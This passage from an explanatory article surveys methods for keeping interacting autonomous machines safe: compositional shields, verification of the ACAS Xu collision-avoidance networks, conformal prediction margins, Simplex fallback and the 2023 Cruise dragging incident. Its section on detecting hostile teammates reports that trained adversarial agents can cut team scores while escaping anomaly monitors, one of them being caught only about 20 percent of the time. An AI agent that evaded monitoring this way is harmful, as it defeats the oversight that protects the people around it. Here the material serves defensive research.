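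Brorholt and colleagues instead give each agent a small shield that needs no communication. They tested this on ten simulated cars in a line, with nine agents following a lead car that speeds up and slows down at random. Once a second, each agent chooses to brake or accelerate at 2 m/s² or to hold its speed. It must not hit the car in front or fall 200 metres or more behind it. A collision brings both cars to a standstill.

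At first the researchers required each car only to keep a safe distance from the car in front. No shield could guarantee this for a car with another behind it, because the car behind might ram it and bring it to a halt, leaving it unable to control its distance to the car in front. Letting it observe the car behind would not have helped, because it still could not have prevented the collision.

The solution is *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee its distance without relying on any other guarantee. The proof for the next car can then assume that it will not be rammed, because the shield of the car behind rules this out. The same argument applies to each car up to the front of the line. Each guarantee depends only on those already established, so the proof is not circular.

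The researchers stopped computing a central shield for a line of three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. With the maximum distance cut from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. All nine agents in the longer line could use copies of one shield, which took 6.5 seconds to compute for the full 200 metres.

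The shielded cars had no collisions in tests. The researchers also trained cars without shields, using the standard algorithm MAPPO and a heavy penalty for unsafe states. These cars crashed less often as training went on but never stopped crashing. The best unshielded policy kept the cars closer together, as the task required, but at the risk of a crash. It scored 16,854, compared with 26,435 with shields, where lower is better. Averaged over nine cars and 100 seconds, these scores correspond to gaps of about 19 and 29 metres.

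A second test involved ten linked units of a chemical plant. None of the storage tanks may overflow, and those of the last two units must not run dry. The last two units cannot guarantee this alone, because their outside supplier might not meet the full demand, but they can if the upstream units are also guaranteed not to run dry. The shields took less than a second to compute. The shielded agents were safe and, when trained one after another, achieved a lower cost than the best unshielded policy (172 compared with 291), so shields do not always reduce performance.

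Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". A wrong choice makes the computation fail to produce a set of shields, so it does not make the agents unsafe. But the method does not guarantee that someone will find suitable promises for a complicated street.

### Promises that depend on each other

Unlike the line of cars, which is ordered from back to front, two cars that meet at a gap have no natural order, since each can enter safely only if the other waits. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this kind of problem. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1.

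If 1 means "enter the gap" and 0 means "wait", a shield that must be safe whatever the other car does has to forbid entering. If both cars have such a shield, neither is ever allowed to enter, so guaranteeing safety this way produces a standoff like the one in Austin. But if one car is guaranteed to always wait, the other can be allowed to enter and a collision is still impossible.

A *contract* in this method is a set of promises, one for each agent. Software first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. It then looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent, so that any combination of actions from these lists keeps all the promises, now and at every later step. The promises can depend on each other because the software checks them all at once. Each agent then chooses actions from its own list without needing to communicate with the others.

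The software collects many valid contracts before training. During training, another algorithm tries them and increasingly selects the ones that earn the team the most reward. It switches contracts only between games. Every contract it can choose has already passed the check, so a poor choice reduces the team's reward but not its safety.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks, including a line of cars, trains on a shared network and robots in a warehouse. In the largest, the software examined up to 12,001 possible contracts and found up to 390 that were valid. In three of the six tasks, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen safety requirement. Where such shields existed, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using ordinary shields, and came close to the result of a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

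The contract specifies who gives way, so it is in effect a convention that engineers have written down and checked. It solves the problem of the two fleets with different rules for narrow streets only if both companies adopt the same contract. Two cars following valid contracts from different libraries could still both enter the gap, because engineers checked each contract separately and not the two in combination.

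### When one partner has no shield

The guarantee in both methods requires every agent to stay within its permitted actions. On a public street, many partners will be people, or machines from companies that haven't agreed to those limits. Suppose the fifth car from the back of the line has no shield. The four cars behind it keep their guarantees as long as it moves in ways the model allows, because each relies only on the cars further back. The cars in front of it lose their guarantees, and the one directly ahead is in danger of being rammed, which its own shield cannot prevent.

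Engineers can restore a guarantee by computing the remaining shields as though the unshielded partner might take any action the model allows. In the narrow street, the shielded car may then enter only when the other car cannot reach the gap in time. If the other car is standing 20 metres from the gap and can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it covers at most 13.5 metres in 3 seconds, so a shielded car that needs 3 seconds to get through can go, whatever the other driver intends. If the other car is standing only 10 metres away, the shielded car has to wait, even if the other driver is waving it through.

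One task that Adalat and colleagues tested has two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. Physical limits do not help here, because either agent could step off its plate at any moment, and the runner could stay safe only by never going through the doors. Under a contract, the two agents promise to stay on the plates until the runner arrives.

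## Mathematical proofs about controllers that interact

Engineers could do without a safety filter if they could prove that the unfiltered controller never reaches an unsafe state. Such a proof must cover every state in which the machine may start and everything its partners may do, and show that no combination of the two leads to an accident.

In an invented example, a car needs 4 seconds to drive through the gap in the narrow street, and its policy is to go whenever the oncoming car is at least 40 metres from the gap. Engineers assume that oncoming cars drive at 5 to 8 m/s. An oncoming car that starts 40 metres away is 32 to 35 metres away after one second, 24 to 30 after two, and 8 to 20 after four. It is still outside the gap, so the first car gets through whatever speed in that range the other driver chooses, even if the speed varies on the way. This calculation covers every case the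 assumption allows, while even a million test drives could miss an exception.

In general, let $R_t$ be the set of states the system could be in at step $t$. With $\pi$ as the controller's policy, $o(x)$ as its observation in state $x$, $A^{-i}$ as the set of permitted partner actions and $f$ as the rule for how the system moves, the next set is

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(o(x)), a^{-i}) : x \in R_t,\; a^{-i} \in A^{-i} \,\}$$

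The controller is safe for $T$ steps if none of the sets $R_0,\dots,R_T$ contains an unsafe state. This calculation checks a particular controller, whereas the reachability calculation in the previous section found what the best possible controller could achieve.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the behaviours of a system with infinitely many states can't all be checked one by one, so software approximates the set of states the system can reach. For a safety proof, it usually calculates a simpler, larger set that contains all the reachable states. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the system can't reach one. If it does contain an unsafe state, that state may be reachable or may be there only because of the approximation.

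### Why the cost grows

The simplest proofs concern a single output of a single network. Many control networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative (off) and otherwise pass it on unchanged (on). Once software has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can handle quickly. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is 1,024 for ten units and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300.

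A proof about a single output can show that a network commands a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead. Whether the turn prevents a collision also depends on how fast the aircraft turns and what the network commands a second later. To prove that it does, engineers need a *closed-loop* proof, in which each output moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the next input. Over $T$ steps, the software has to analyse $T$ copies of the network. If the partners are also neural networks, each adds its own copies, and $N$ agents with $n$ units each have up to $2^{nNT}$ activation patterns. Two cars with ten units each, followed for five steps, have up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Good tools rule out most patterns without examining them, but the computation required still tends to rise steeply with each added unit, agent or step.

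### How ACAS X computes its advice

Collision avoidance between aircraft is one of the most studied cases. The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules and predicts that pilots will respond after exactly five seconds. The newer one, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table computed in advance from a probabilistic model, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

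The model is a Markov decision process, the single-agent version of the Markov game. Each state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and the advice currently displayed. Every outcome has a penalty. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested a version in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* with a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for a first alert. Leaving later penalties aside, a first alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point.

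The computation works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. At that moment the cost of each state is obvious: 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 if they are not. With $k$ seconds to go, the expected cost of giving advice $a$ in state $s$ is its immediate cost $C$ plus the average cost of what follows:

$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

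The software fills in the table one second at a time and records the advice with the lowest penalty for each state. Kochenderfer and colleagues needed up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer produced the 300-megabyte table in about ten minutes.

The model includes two partners. The pilot of the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random. The pilot on board is also a partner, because ACAS X only gives advice. In the tested version, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1/6 chance of starting to do so each second, so the average delay is five seconds. The chance that a pilot has still not responded after ten of these one-second steps is $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16 percent, so the table also covers pilots who respond very late or not at all before the aircraft meet. If the advice changes, the chance of a response is 1/4 each second, and in one variant the pilot may keep following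 the old advice until then. During the flight, the system uses Bayes' rule to estimate from the aircraft's vertical speed whether the pilot is responding.

In simulations, ACAS X had a 47 percent lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40 percent fewer alerts. But on approaches to parallel runways, which Kochenderfer and colleagues had not included in the model, it gave 38 percent more alerts.

A table that minimises the average penalty still allows some collisions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) proves that, if the intruder is less manoeuvrable than the aircraft, safe advice from ACAS X always leaves the aircraft a way to avoid a near-collision, even when the intruder is trying to cause one. The pilot or controller still has to carry out that manoeuvre.

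### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, advises turns to the left or right. Its table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified flight computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes neural networks that imitate the table and need a thousandth of the space. The networks learned from the table's scores rather than from trial and error.

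An early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU units. It receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and it scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Since the networks only approximate the table, a safe table would not guarantee safe networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents software that searches for an input on which a network breaks a stated property. If the software proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in the range. The search starts without fixing which units are on. When a unit's values break the ReLU rule, the software adjusts them, and it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repeated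 adjustments to the same unit. For each of the ten properties tested, the average depth of the splits was at most 69, far less than the number of units (300).

The researchers proved for 42 networks that an intruder directly ahead never produces the advice "no turn". These proofs took almost eight hours in total. For one network, they proved that a nearby intruder approaching from the left always produces a strong right turn. Another property required the network either to continue a weak left turn or to end the advice when the aircraft were far apart in height, but the software found an input where the tested network did neither. One check ran out of time. They also proved that such problems are NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

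These results were a breakthrough for neural networks, but none of them is a closed-loop proof.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed easy conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone immediately turns at exactly the advised rate. A real system has to cope with much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

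They made the number of cases finite by rounding each state to a grid before passing it to the network. They could then simply run the network on each rounded state without analysing its units. They worked backwards from every near-collision, meaning that the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these into 4 areas of position, 11 ranges of drone speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous pieces of advice and 2 kinds of vertical motion:

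$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

For each combination, the software calculated which states one second earlier could have led to it. It kept only the states in which the network would have given the necessary advice, then repeated the step from those. If no earlier states remained, that near-collision was impossible. If the software reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range, a normal encounter could end in that near-collision.

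The software usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and the aircraft still came too close when Bak and Tran replayed it without rounding. In one case, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In a third, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input caused the failure.

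A proof that took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases showed that the rounded system is safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners cruise, so the result is of little use for most drones. The original system had a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

Random testing would have been a poor substitute because it rarely found near-collisions when the aircraft's heights were converging. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters, as many as in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated this 100 times. Each batch contained an average of 17 near-collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when their heights were converging, so at least 93 of the 100 batches in the converging case contained none. The earlier evaluation also compared the number of near-collisions with and without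 the system. This comparison can hide failures like that of the drone that turned back into danger, because a system may prevent many collisions and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

### What has happened since

The ten properties from 2017 are now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 checks of these networks with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools still try to prove a property of a single output, namely that small changes to the pixels do not change the label.

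Closed-loop proofs remain much harder. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a common exact way of encoding a network together with the machine's motion does not scale to large networks, and it tries to adapt the faster methods for single outputs to the closed loop. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines calculations forwards and backwards in time, because the computation needed for either grows quickly with the number of variables.

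Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran small networks on every grid point of a collision-avoidance table and stored the correct advice wherever a network got it wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the current point is not among them. The networks were right for 99.65 percent of the points in a horizontal system and 97.77 percent in a vertical one. With the corrections, the two systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, and a current flight computer has 512.

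This guarantees agreement with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. It does not show that the table prevents collisions, and it does not cover the states between grid points. The researchers also used simplified open-source systems. Each part of the horizontal system has 53,792 grid points, while they estimate that the standardised ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion.

### Two robots in a nuclear plant

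Engineers can also complete the proof first and then let the agents learn within the limits it sets. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to two simulated robots that patrol six rooms of a nuclear plant. The robots must visit every room at least three times without draining their batteries, and room 4 contains enough radiation to damage them.

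The researchers first built a simplified model that leaves out the robots' exact routes. It tracks each robot's room, whether each room has had zero, one, two or at least three visits, and the robots' battery use and radiation risk. For battery use, it assumes the longest distance between two rooms. With two robots and six rooms, there are at most $6^2 \times 4^6 = 147{,}456$ combinations of robot positions and visit counts, and a third robot would multiply this by six.

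*Quantitative verification* examines all the states of such a model and calculates how likely an event is, or how large a total becomes. The researchers required a probability of at least 0.80 that every room gets its three visits, a remaining battery level of at least 0.35 and a total risk of damage of at most 0.20. Each visit to room 4 carries a risk of 0.03 if the robot enters and leaves through hallway A, 0.07 if it uses hallway D both times, and 0.04 if it uses each hallway once. Three visits therefore carry a total risk of at least 0.09. Three visits using only hallway D would total 0.21, which exceeds the limit. Adding the risks slightly overestimates the chance of damage, which is $1 - 0.93^3$, or 19.6 percent, for three independent risks of 0.07.

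A program called PRISM then found a joint policy that met all three requirements. The resulting restrictions gave each robot two rooms of its own and left two for them to share. Finally, the robots trained for 200 runs in a more detailed simulator, choosing only from actions that the restrictions allowed.

Robots that learned without restrictions needed more than 150 runs before they reliably completed the patrol. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but violated the battery limit. The restricted robots learned faster and never exceeded the risk limit. They also met the battery limit from very early in training, though apparently not from the first run.

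The guarantee is a probability, and a requirement of 0.80 allows one patrol in five to fail. A stricter requirement would help only if the model's probabilities were accurate enough. A model that rounds the risk of one visit to 0.03 could not support a claim of two failures in a million. Riley and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to the simplified model and may not hold if that model leaves out something important. Breakdowns would be one such omission. If one robot broke down, the other's restrictions would keep it out of its partner's two rooms, so the patrol would fail.

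### Several neural networks at once

Riley and colleagues' software checked a model of the task without examining any neural network. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) analyses the networks of several interacting agents. These networks are recurrent, which means they carry information from one step to the next. The environment can be uncertain, so the same actions in the same state may have several results, and the proof has to cover all of them.

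The researchers tested teams of two and four agents that have to spread out over two or four landmarks. Each network had two recurrent layers of eight units and an output layer, and the agents could start anywhere in a square. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps coming back to one, over periods of up to nine steps. They did not check for collisions. Checking four agents over nine steps involves $4 \times 16 \times 9 = 576$ copies of recurrent units, almost twice the number of units in one ACAS Xu network. The computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

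A controller that acts ten times a second would take nine steps in 0.9 seconds, which is too short to cover a meeting in a narrow street. With a single agent, the method could handle larger networks. For a simulated moon lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units, checking the lander's tilt after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method.

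Some proofs cover an unlimited time by using an *invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that one network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, but they also showed that no algorithm can answer every question about unlimited time.

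In the team experiments, the partners' behaviour was completely known because the software had their networks. The results therefore hold only for those exact networks, and retraining one agent would require a new proof for the whole team. On a public street, one company does not have another company's network. Its engineers could instead assume that the partner may take any action within stated limits, as in the example at the start of this section. The proof would then not depend on the partner's software and would usually take less computation, but setting the limits would involve the same compromise as in a safety filter.

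### When the model is wrong

If a controller with a valid proof has an accident, some assumption behind the proof was false. In the narrow street, the oncoming driver might speed up to 11 m/s and cover 44 metres in 4 seconds, which is enough to reach the gap. The sensors might report a distance of 40 metres when it is 30, so that even a driver who keeps to 8 m/s reaches the gap within those 4 seconds. Or the road might be slippery, so that the controlled car needs 5.5 seconds instead of 4.

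Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured how much a wrong model of a partner can reduce safety. They computed one table for pilots who always respond on time and another for pilots who respond with a certain probability each second, then tested each table with both kinds of pilot in half a million simulated encounters. They reported near-collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Source of the advice | Punctual pilots | Variable pilots |
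|---|---|---|
| Table computed for punctual pilots | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Table computed for variable pilots | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |

The table for punctual pilots is optimal when pilots are punctual, but its near-collision rate rises by 142 percent when they are not. The table that allows for late responses is almost as safe with punctual pilots and has only half as many near-collisions with variable ones. The model of variable pilots is still a simplification, because their response does not depend on the type of encounter. Londner and Moss warn in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that simulations with such models can underestimate the risk of collision.

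Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones assumes that the intruder flies straight. This assumption fails even in the ordinary case where the intruder is another drone with ACAS Xu, because that drone will turn as well. The proof therefore does not cover encounters between two drones that both use the system.

A controller can also work out during the encounter which assumption applies. In an example based on ACAS X, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses radio calls and the intruder's movement to distinguish intruders that follow the system's advice from those that do not. The method allows an error probability of one in ten million per encounter, so it requires two supporting observations before it treats an intruder as compliant. The guarantee is therefore also probabilistic, and it depends on how reliable those observations are.

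Errors in the model of the aircraft's motion can be harder to notice. Bak and Tran checked for near-collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so the checks could miss a near-collision. Bak and Tran point out that the method could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states, but larger sets make the proof more likely to fail for a system that is safe.

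## Monitoring partners and falling back when they deviate

A proof or a safety filter holds only while the partner stays within the assumed limits, so a controller needs to detect when the partner leaves them. In the narrow street, a car that has entered the gap can predict where the oncoming car will be a second later and compare the prediction with what happens. If the difference is too large to be chance, the car abandons its plan and switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping. Once the danger has passed, it has to return to normal driving. Any of these steps can fail, and together they may take more time than the car has.

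### Turning past errors into a safety margin

*Conformal prediction* uses the errors of earlier predictions to draw a region around the predicted position that contains the partner's true position with a chosen probability. Engineers record $K$ meetings, measure the prediction error in each, and sort the errors by size. If they accept a miss rate of $\epsilon$, the radius of the region is the $k$-th smallest error, where

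$$k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give this formula and set the radius to infinity if $k$ is larger than $K$.

If engineers have 19 recorded meetings and accept a miss rate of 10 percent, then $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the region is a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around the predicted position, and a car that must stay 2 metres from its partner plans to stay 3.4 metres from that position. This works because the error in the next meeting is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th. The predictor can be any neural network, but a less accurate one produces a larger circle.

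The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected. With only 19 recordings, there is about an 8 percent chance that the circle will contain the partner less than 80 percent of the time. Small miss rates also require many recordings, and for the break-even rate of two in a million in the earlier driving example, the radius is infinite unless engineers have at least 499,999 recorded meetings.

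The ranking argument also holds only if the next partner comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. If another company's robotaxis made up 5 percent of the recorded meetings, the region could miss in every one of those meetings and still reach its 90 percent target overall.

### When the car's plan changes the partner

The controller can break this assumption by itself. Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a car that passes close to them, then use the errors in predicting their movements to give the car a wider margin. The car now slows down earlier, so some pedestrians who would have waited step out, and the recorded errors no longer match how pedestrians behave. New recordings would produce a new margin, which would change the car's plan and the pedestrians' behaviour again.

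In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who veers away from it. They deliberately used a predictor that did not account for this reaction. They wanted a region that would contain 90 percent of the pedestrian's paths, but when they calibrated it only once, the share that stayed inside fell to almost zero.

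Their repair recalibrates after every change of plan and adds a margin for the partner's reaction to the next change:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

Here $q_j$ is the radius calibrated under the current plan $\pi_j$, and $\beta$ limits how far the partner's path can shift for a given change of plan. The new plan itself depends on the new radius, so the researchers derived a formula that needs only the old radius. When the radius is shrinking, it is

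$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ combines $\beta$ with how strongly the plan depends on the radius. In a test with simulated quadcopters, $\kappa$ was 0.6 and the starting radius was a very cautious 8 metres. The first calibration gave 1.31 metres, but the method reduced the radius only to $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6$, or 3.82 metres. After five updates it was about 1 metre. In both tests the repaired regions met the 90 percent target throughout.

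The limit $\beta$ is a partner assumption, because it requires that a small change in the car's plan can cause only a small change in the partner's path. This is doubtful for a pedestrian deciding whether to step off the kerb. The simulated pedestrian also always moved away from the car, so leaving the region did not necessarily bring the two closer together. The quadcopter test was also easy, as every method, including those without the repair, avoided all collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters having trained together under one collision-avoiding policy. Their proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3, so it did not cover the quadcopter test, although the radius did settle.

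Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they smooth the changes instead of adding a margin. They simulated vehicles that cross paths and react to each other, and compared one calibration with several smaller ones, with and without retraining the predictor each time. A miss means a vehicle was outside its predicted region. All figures are percentages.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Target for misses | Misses | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely |
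|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Once | 15 | 0.3 | 0 | 90.5 |
| Two | Repeated | 15 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 |
| Two | Repeated, with retraining | 15 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 |
| Three | Once | 10 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Three | Repeated | 10 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Three | Repeated, with retraining | 10 | 7.1 | 0 | 97.0 |

A single calibration made the controlled vehicle so cautious in runs with two vehicles that it sometimes ended in a deadlock, but it made the vehicles overconfident when there were three and all of them used such regions. Calibrating only once can therefore make vehicles either too cautious or too confident, and engineers may not know which in advance. Repeated calibration is not clearly safer. In the 200 runs with two vehicles, it replaced some deadlocks with one to three collisions. With three vehicles and no retraining, the regions began to change again when the researchers continued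 past the stopping point.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recomputes the prediction regions during operation by simulating how people would react to each plan the robot considers. It therefore assumes that the simulated people react as real people would. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses changes the controller may not have caused, such as denser traffic, poor visibility or different social norms.

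### Detecting a faulty or hostile teammate

A region that ordinary partners leave in one meeting out of ten makes a poor alarm. A better one adds up evidence over several steps. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a detector for teams of learned agents. Each agent has a neural network that predicts, from the agent's own observations, how likely each possible action of a teammate is. If the teammate takes action $a_t$ and the predicted density is $f_t$, its score is

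$$z_t = \log \frac{f_t(a_t)}{\max_a f_t(a)}$$

The score is zero for the most expected action and falls as the action becomes more surprising. For a normal teammate it has a known mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The detector keeps a running sum, a method known as CUSUM:

$$c_t = \max\Big\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\Big\}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $c_t$ passes a threshold. The allowance $w$ keeps ordinary variation from building up. A second sum, with the sign reversed, catches teammates that follow the prediction too closely.

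Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 7. A teammate whose scores are 2.5 standard deviations below normal adds 2 per step and sets off the alarm at the fourth step. A teammate 0.7 below normal adds 0.2 per step and takes 36 steps. If a teammate is only 0.4 below normal, the sum tends back to zero, and only random variation would set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms.

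Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated games. They report its accuracy as the AUC, the probability that it ranks an attacked run as more suspicious than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against an adversary trained to do the most damage, the AUC was at least 0.99 in all four games, and detection took fewer than five steps on average at a very low false alarm rate. The average excludes attacks the detector missed.

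Some of the researchers' results are less reassuring than their conclusion that only attacks with little effect can escape detection. In a game of pursuit, a teammate that acted at random, as a broken machine might, cut the team's score from 101.8 to 68.1. That was nearly as low as the 64.9 with the trained adversary, yet the detection AUC was only 0.84. In a game where walking robots carry a package, a subtler attack lowered the score from −12.7 to −42.7, and the AUC was 0.67.

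*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Kazari, Shereen and Dán, describes an earlier version for agents with a fixed list of actions, which had a clearer failure. In StarCraft, it detected most types of attack in under ten steps on average, or about 20 if the attack began partway through a game, with almost no false alarms. But in a game where agents gather food, the researchers trained an adversary that did as much damage as the strongest attack and was caught only about 20 percent of the time. They suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common for them to judge one another, or that the task needed such exact cooperation that a small deviation could ruin it. The second explanation would also be a concern for two cars in a tight gap, where a small deviation could cause a collision.

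### Detection delay and the time before a collision

Detection delays in these games are measured in steps. For a controller that acts ten times a second, five steps take half a second, ten take one second and 20 take two seconds. In the earlier head-on example, two cars approached each other at 30 km/h and one needed a gap of 26 metres to react and stop before the other reached it. Each extra second of detection adds about 17 metres, so a delay of five steps raises the required gap to 34 metres, ten steps to 42 metres and 20 steps to 59 metres. If the cars are only 26 metres apart and neither brakes, they collide after about 1.5 seconds, before a detector that needs 20 steps can raise an alarm.

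*SafeCoop* (2025), a study of cooperative driving, rewards early detection by multiplying the credit by 0.95 for every step that passes, so a detection after 20 steps still earns 36 percent. That may be fair for a slow attack on a team, but in the narrow street a detection that late should earn nothing.

False alarms limit how far engineers can shorten the delay. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent per meeting, a fleet with 10,000 meetings a day would have about 100 false alarms a day. If partners deviated in one meeting out of 10,000, nearly all alarms would be false. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the drivers behind it.

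*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) analyses CUSUM with several sensors and finds that, in theory, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Going from one false alarm per thousand steps to one per million would roughly double the delay. But a single compromised sensor can make the delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, so the same change could make the delay a thousand times longer. The paper also offers a scheme that restores logarithmic growth.

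A controller that correctly detects a faulty partner must still decide how to respond. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, studied simulated traffic lights that share information, some of them faulty. On a grid of 100 junctions with ten stuck on one phase, the detector reached an AUC of 0.98. It always flagged as many junctions as were faulty, a number that no real operator would know. On average, it flagged 7.6 of the ten faulty junctions and 2.4 healthy ones. For junctions with noisy sensors, it did little better than chance. Cutting off communication with flagged junctions helped in some cases but made traffic significantly worse in one of the noise tests.

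These detectors suit problems that develop over many steps, such as a drone that has stopped doing its share of a search. In a close encounter, a safety filter protects a car better because it works without identifying what is wrong with the other driver.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, such as a learned one. They pair it with a simple controller that they have verified, and a monitor switches between them. The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the machine can leave $S$, the set of states from which that controller can keep the machine safe.

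In the head-on example, a simple controller that only brakes needs a gap of 26 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the gap can shrink by 1.7 metres between checks, so it has to switch to the simple controller when the gap is about 28 metres. The monitor does not have to identify whether the other driver is careless, hostile or asleep. A safety filter usually corrects a single action, but in Simplex the simple controller keeps control until the monitor determines that it is safe to switch back. Engineers usually set a stricter condition for switching back, perhaps a gap of 35 metres, because otherwise the car could alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

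The simple controller's proof still assumes that the oncoming driver does not accelerate. Stopping also affects everyone else on the road, and the standoffs in Austin showed that a stopped car can keep others from moving.

### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

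A commissioned report by the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car's software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own location (Reuters, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, 2024). These errors made the car drive on instead of making an emergency stop. According to Fortune (2024), the car had classified the crash as a side impact.

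The car dragged the person beneath it because it chose to pull over using the same faulty model of the scene that had made a fallback necessary. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but here the car was already stationary, and staying there would have prevented the dragging. A mathematical proof of the pull-over manoeuvre would not have helped, since any such proof would have rested on the assumption that nobody was under the car.

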